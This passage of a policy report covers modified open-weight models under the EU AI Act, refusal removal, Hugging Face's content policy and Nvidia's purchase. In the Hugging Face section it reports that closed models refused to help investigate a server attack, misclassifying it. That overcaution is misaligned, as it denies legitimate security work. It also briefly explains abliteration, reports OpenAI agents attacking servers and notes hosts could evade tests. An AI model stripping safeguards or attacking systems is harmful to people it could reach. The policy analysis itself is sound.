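None of the six checks measures refusals. A host could save money by running fewer experts per token and perhaps still pass, since this change raised Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful compliance by 18 points but lowered its MMLU score by less than two. Adding a few hundred harmful requests to the checks would take little extra time in a 15-hour run. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it ranks, so customers would have more reason to trust the results if an independent group ran the tests. That group would need to use ordinary customer accounts, because a host that recognises a test can run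 it on a better version of the model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

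Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third threshold in April 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

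A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

*EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, points out that the threshold never applies to the original provider. Any later change made by that company or on its behalf counts as part of the same model. Meta therefore remains the provider of its own 4-bit files for Muse Glimmer. Responsibility for a version that Unsloth makes with early access from Qwen is less clear, because it depends on whether Unsloth is acting on Qwen's behalf.

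### How far compression falls below the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute after about 16 trillion tokens, so it probably counts as a model with systemic risk. A modifier who doesn't know the model's training compute would use the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, or 2 FLOP per active parameter.

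The table applies these formulas to K3, on the assumption that plain rounding takes ten operations per weight. The pruning row uses 1.42 million tokens, the number runrunway used to score the experts. The fine-tuning row uses 305 million, the number O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore biological knowledge to their filtered models.

| Change to Kimi K3 | Computation (FLOP) | Fraction of the threshold |
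|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding of every weight | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 1 / 119 billion |
| Scoring experts for pruning | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1 / 11 million |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1 / 17,500 |
| Fine-tuning on 5.3 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

Even the first two rows probably overstate the legal figure, because the guidelines count computation used for training, and rounding weights and deleting experts involve no training.

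When a model is made by merging existing weights, the guidelines count the computation used to train those weights. TNG made Chimera with only simple arithmetic on files, but the training of both DeepSeek parents might count towards its total. If the Commission applied this rule to modifications, a merge could cross the threshold while deleting half of a model's experts would not.

### Whether compute measures the change in risk

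The Commission chose compute as the measure because modifiers can estimate it fairly easily. It made the threshold relative so that large and small models are treated alike, since the same amount of extra data takes more computation in a larger model. The Commission accepts that few current modifications reach the threshold and calls it mainly forward-looking.

However, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. A company could spend a third of the original compute teaching a model Finnish and Estonian without making it more dangerous. Removing refusals takes minutes, but Tech Against Terrorism scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 on its safety benchmark and a version without refusals at about 3.

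Compute also says nothing about how many more people can run a compressed version.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's consultation in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls capability evaluations the best measure of whether a model is general-purpose but accepts that compute offers legal certainty for now. Capability tests alone would not be enough for modified models, since a model can lose its refusals and keep the same capabilities, so the Commission would need to assess refusals too.

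Under the existing wording, the test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute figure is only indicative. The Commission could therefore argue that removing a model's safeguards meets the test, even though it takes almost no compute. Enforcement would still be difficult against an anonymous uploader. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude hobbyists.

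The Commission justifies the extra duties for large modifications by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such modifications change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should consider smaller, predictable changes in its own assessment. For example, people will almost certainly quantise a popular model and remove its refusals within days of its release.

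### Open-source models with systemic risk

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the weights and information about the model's design and use are public. These providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

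A model with systemic risk loses all of these exemptions, whatever its licence. If K3 passed 10²⁵ FLOP, Moonshot has the same duties in the EU as the developer of a closed model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, though this would not remove copies already downloaded.

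Whether a smaller model qualifies for the exemptions depends partly on its licence. A limit based on the number of users, like the one in Llama 3's licence, disqualifies it. A model can keep its open-source status if the developer imposes proportionate safety restrictions or makes reasonable checks on who downloads it.

### What Hugging Face allows

The guidelines treat a developer who uploads a model to an online repository as the provider, not the company that runs it. Hugging Face's content policy is therefore the main control on what the site hosts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks the policy, quotes its bans on terrorist content, sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent. ConductAtlas adds that uploaders must reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can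 remove content and suspend accounts, and reserves the right to moderate other material as the technology develops.

These categories describe harmful content, while a model without refusals is a tool that can produce such content among many other things. The duty to reduce misuse could arguably cover someone who removes a model's refusals, but the company evidently doesn't apply the policy that way, since many thousands of such models remain on the site.

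Yacine Jernite, a senior employee at Hugging Face, told CBS News that the company moderates continually but that an "abliterated" model is not necessarily harmful. Abliteration finds the pattern in a model's weights that leads to refusals and cancels it. Jernite gave the example of an attack on Hugging Face's servers by OpenAI agents. Advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the request as an attempted attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models.

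The example supports open weights more than it supports abliteration, because nothing in the account suggests that anyone had removed those models' refusals.

Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban models whose safeguards someone has removed. Every such model it tested failed its benchmark, while ordinary open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether the user could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organization found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use these models.

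A ban would make the models harder to find but wouldn't remove existing copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced image models from another site, Civitai, to copies that people had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could instead ask users to verify their identity before downloading abliterated models, or require uploaders to publish a refusal test. This would make access harder for casual users without cutting off security researchers.

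### Nvidia's purchase of the platform

Hugging Face may soon have an owner with its own interest in these decisions. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, reports that Nvidia agreed on 3 September to buy the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open and neutral between hardware makers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips.

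In late October, Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice was asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI (NDTV, *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The inquiry concerns competition, not the safety of modified models, but the new owner would also control the site's content policy. Nvidia publishes compressed models and sells the processors that run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's resources can improve safety and model evaluation on the site. That could include routine tests of popular derivatives.

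### The US debate over open weights

In July 2026 Huang published an open letter that he and others had written in favour of open weights. Lilly lists Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Mozilla and Perplexity among the signatories. The letter argues that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, speed up innovation and let every country and company adapt AI to its needs. Meta and the other signatories see wide distribution as a safety measure as well as a commercial one. The Indian Express describes Silicon Valley as increasingly divided over how to respond to new Chinese open models.

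Tech Against Terrorism wants stripped models banned from public repositories. It also wants developers to make refusals harder to remove before release, and governments and developers to pay for independent benchmarks. It says it is not asking for an end to open releases or a slowdown in AI development. Jernite calls some of the group's recommendations incompatible with open research and warns that they could make the wider ecosystem less safe.

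Part of this disagreement is about facts, including the open question of how much a modified model adds to what an attacker can already get from search engines and other models. Experiments that compare what people achieve with and without the model could measure this, but refusal scores can't. The two sides also disagree about whether safeguards can last. The evidence so far suggests that developers can make safeguards slower and more expensive to remove, but no known method stops a determined person who has the weights.

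The benefit to defenders is the least measured. In Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, Huang argues that openness gives defenders an "asymmetric advantage" because potentially far more people protect systems than attack them. Having more defenders doesn't guarantee an advantage, since an attacker needs only one weakness that they haven't fixed. Hugging Face's response to the attack on its servers is an example of the benefit, but it is a single case from a company with a strong interest in open models.

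Better evidence would not settle who should bear the remaining risk. The developer and its users gain from a release, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. Apache 2.0 disclaims liability for the licensed work, and the Commission's guidelines don't cover liability law. Holding developers liable for every derivative would discourage releases, because developers can't control or recall the copies. Victims may also struggle to recover damages from uploaders, because most have little money and some are anonymous.

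Rules for the platform would be the easiest to enforce, since one company handles so much of the distribution. But a platform that could be liable for the models it hosts would have a strong incentive to delete any doubtful ones, including models that security researchers need.
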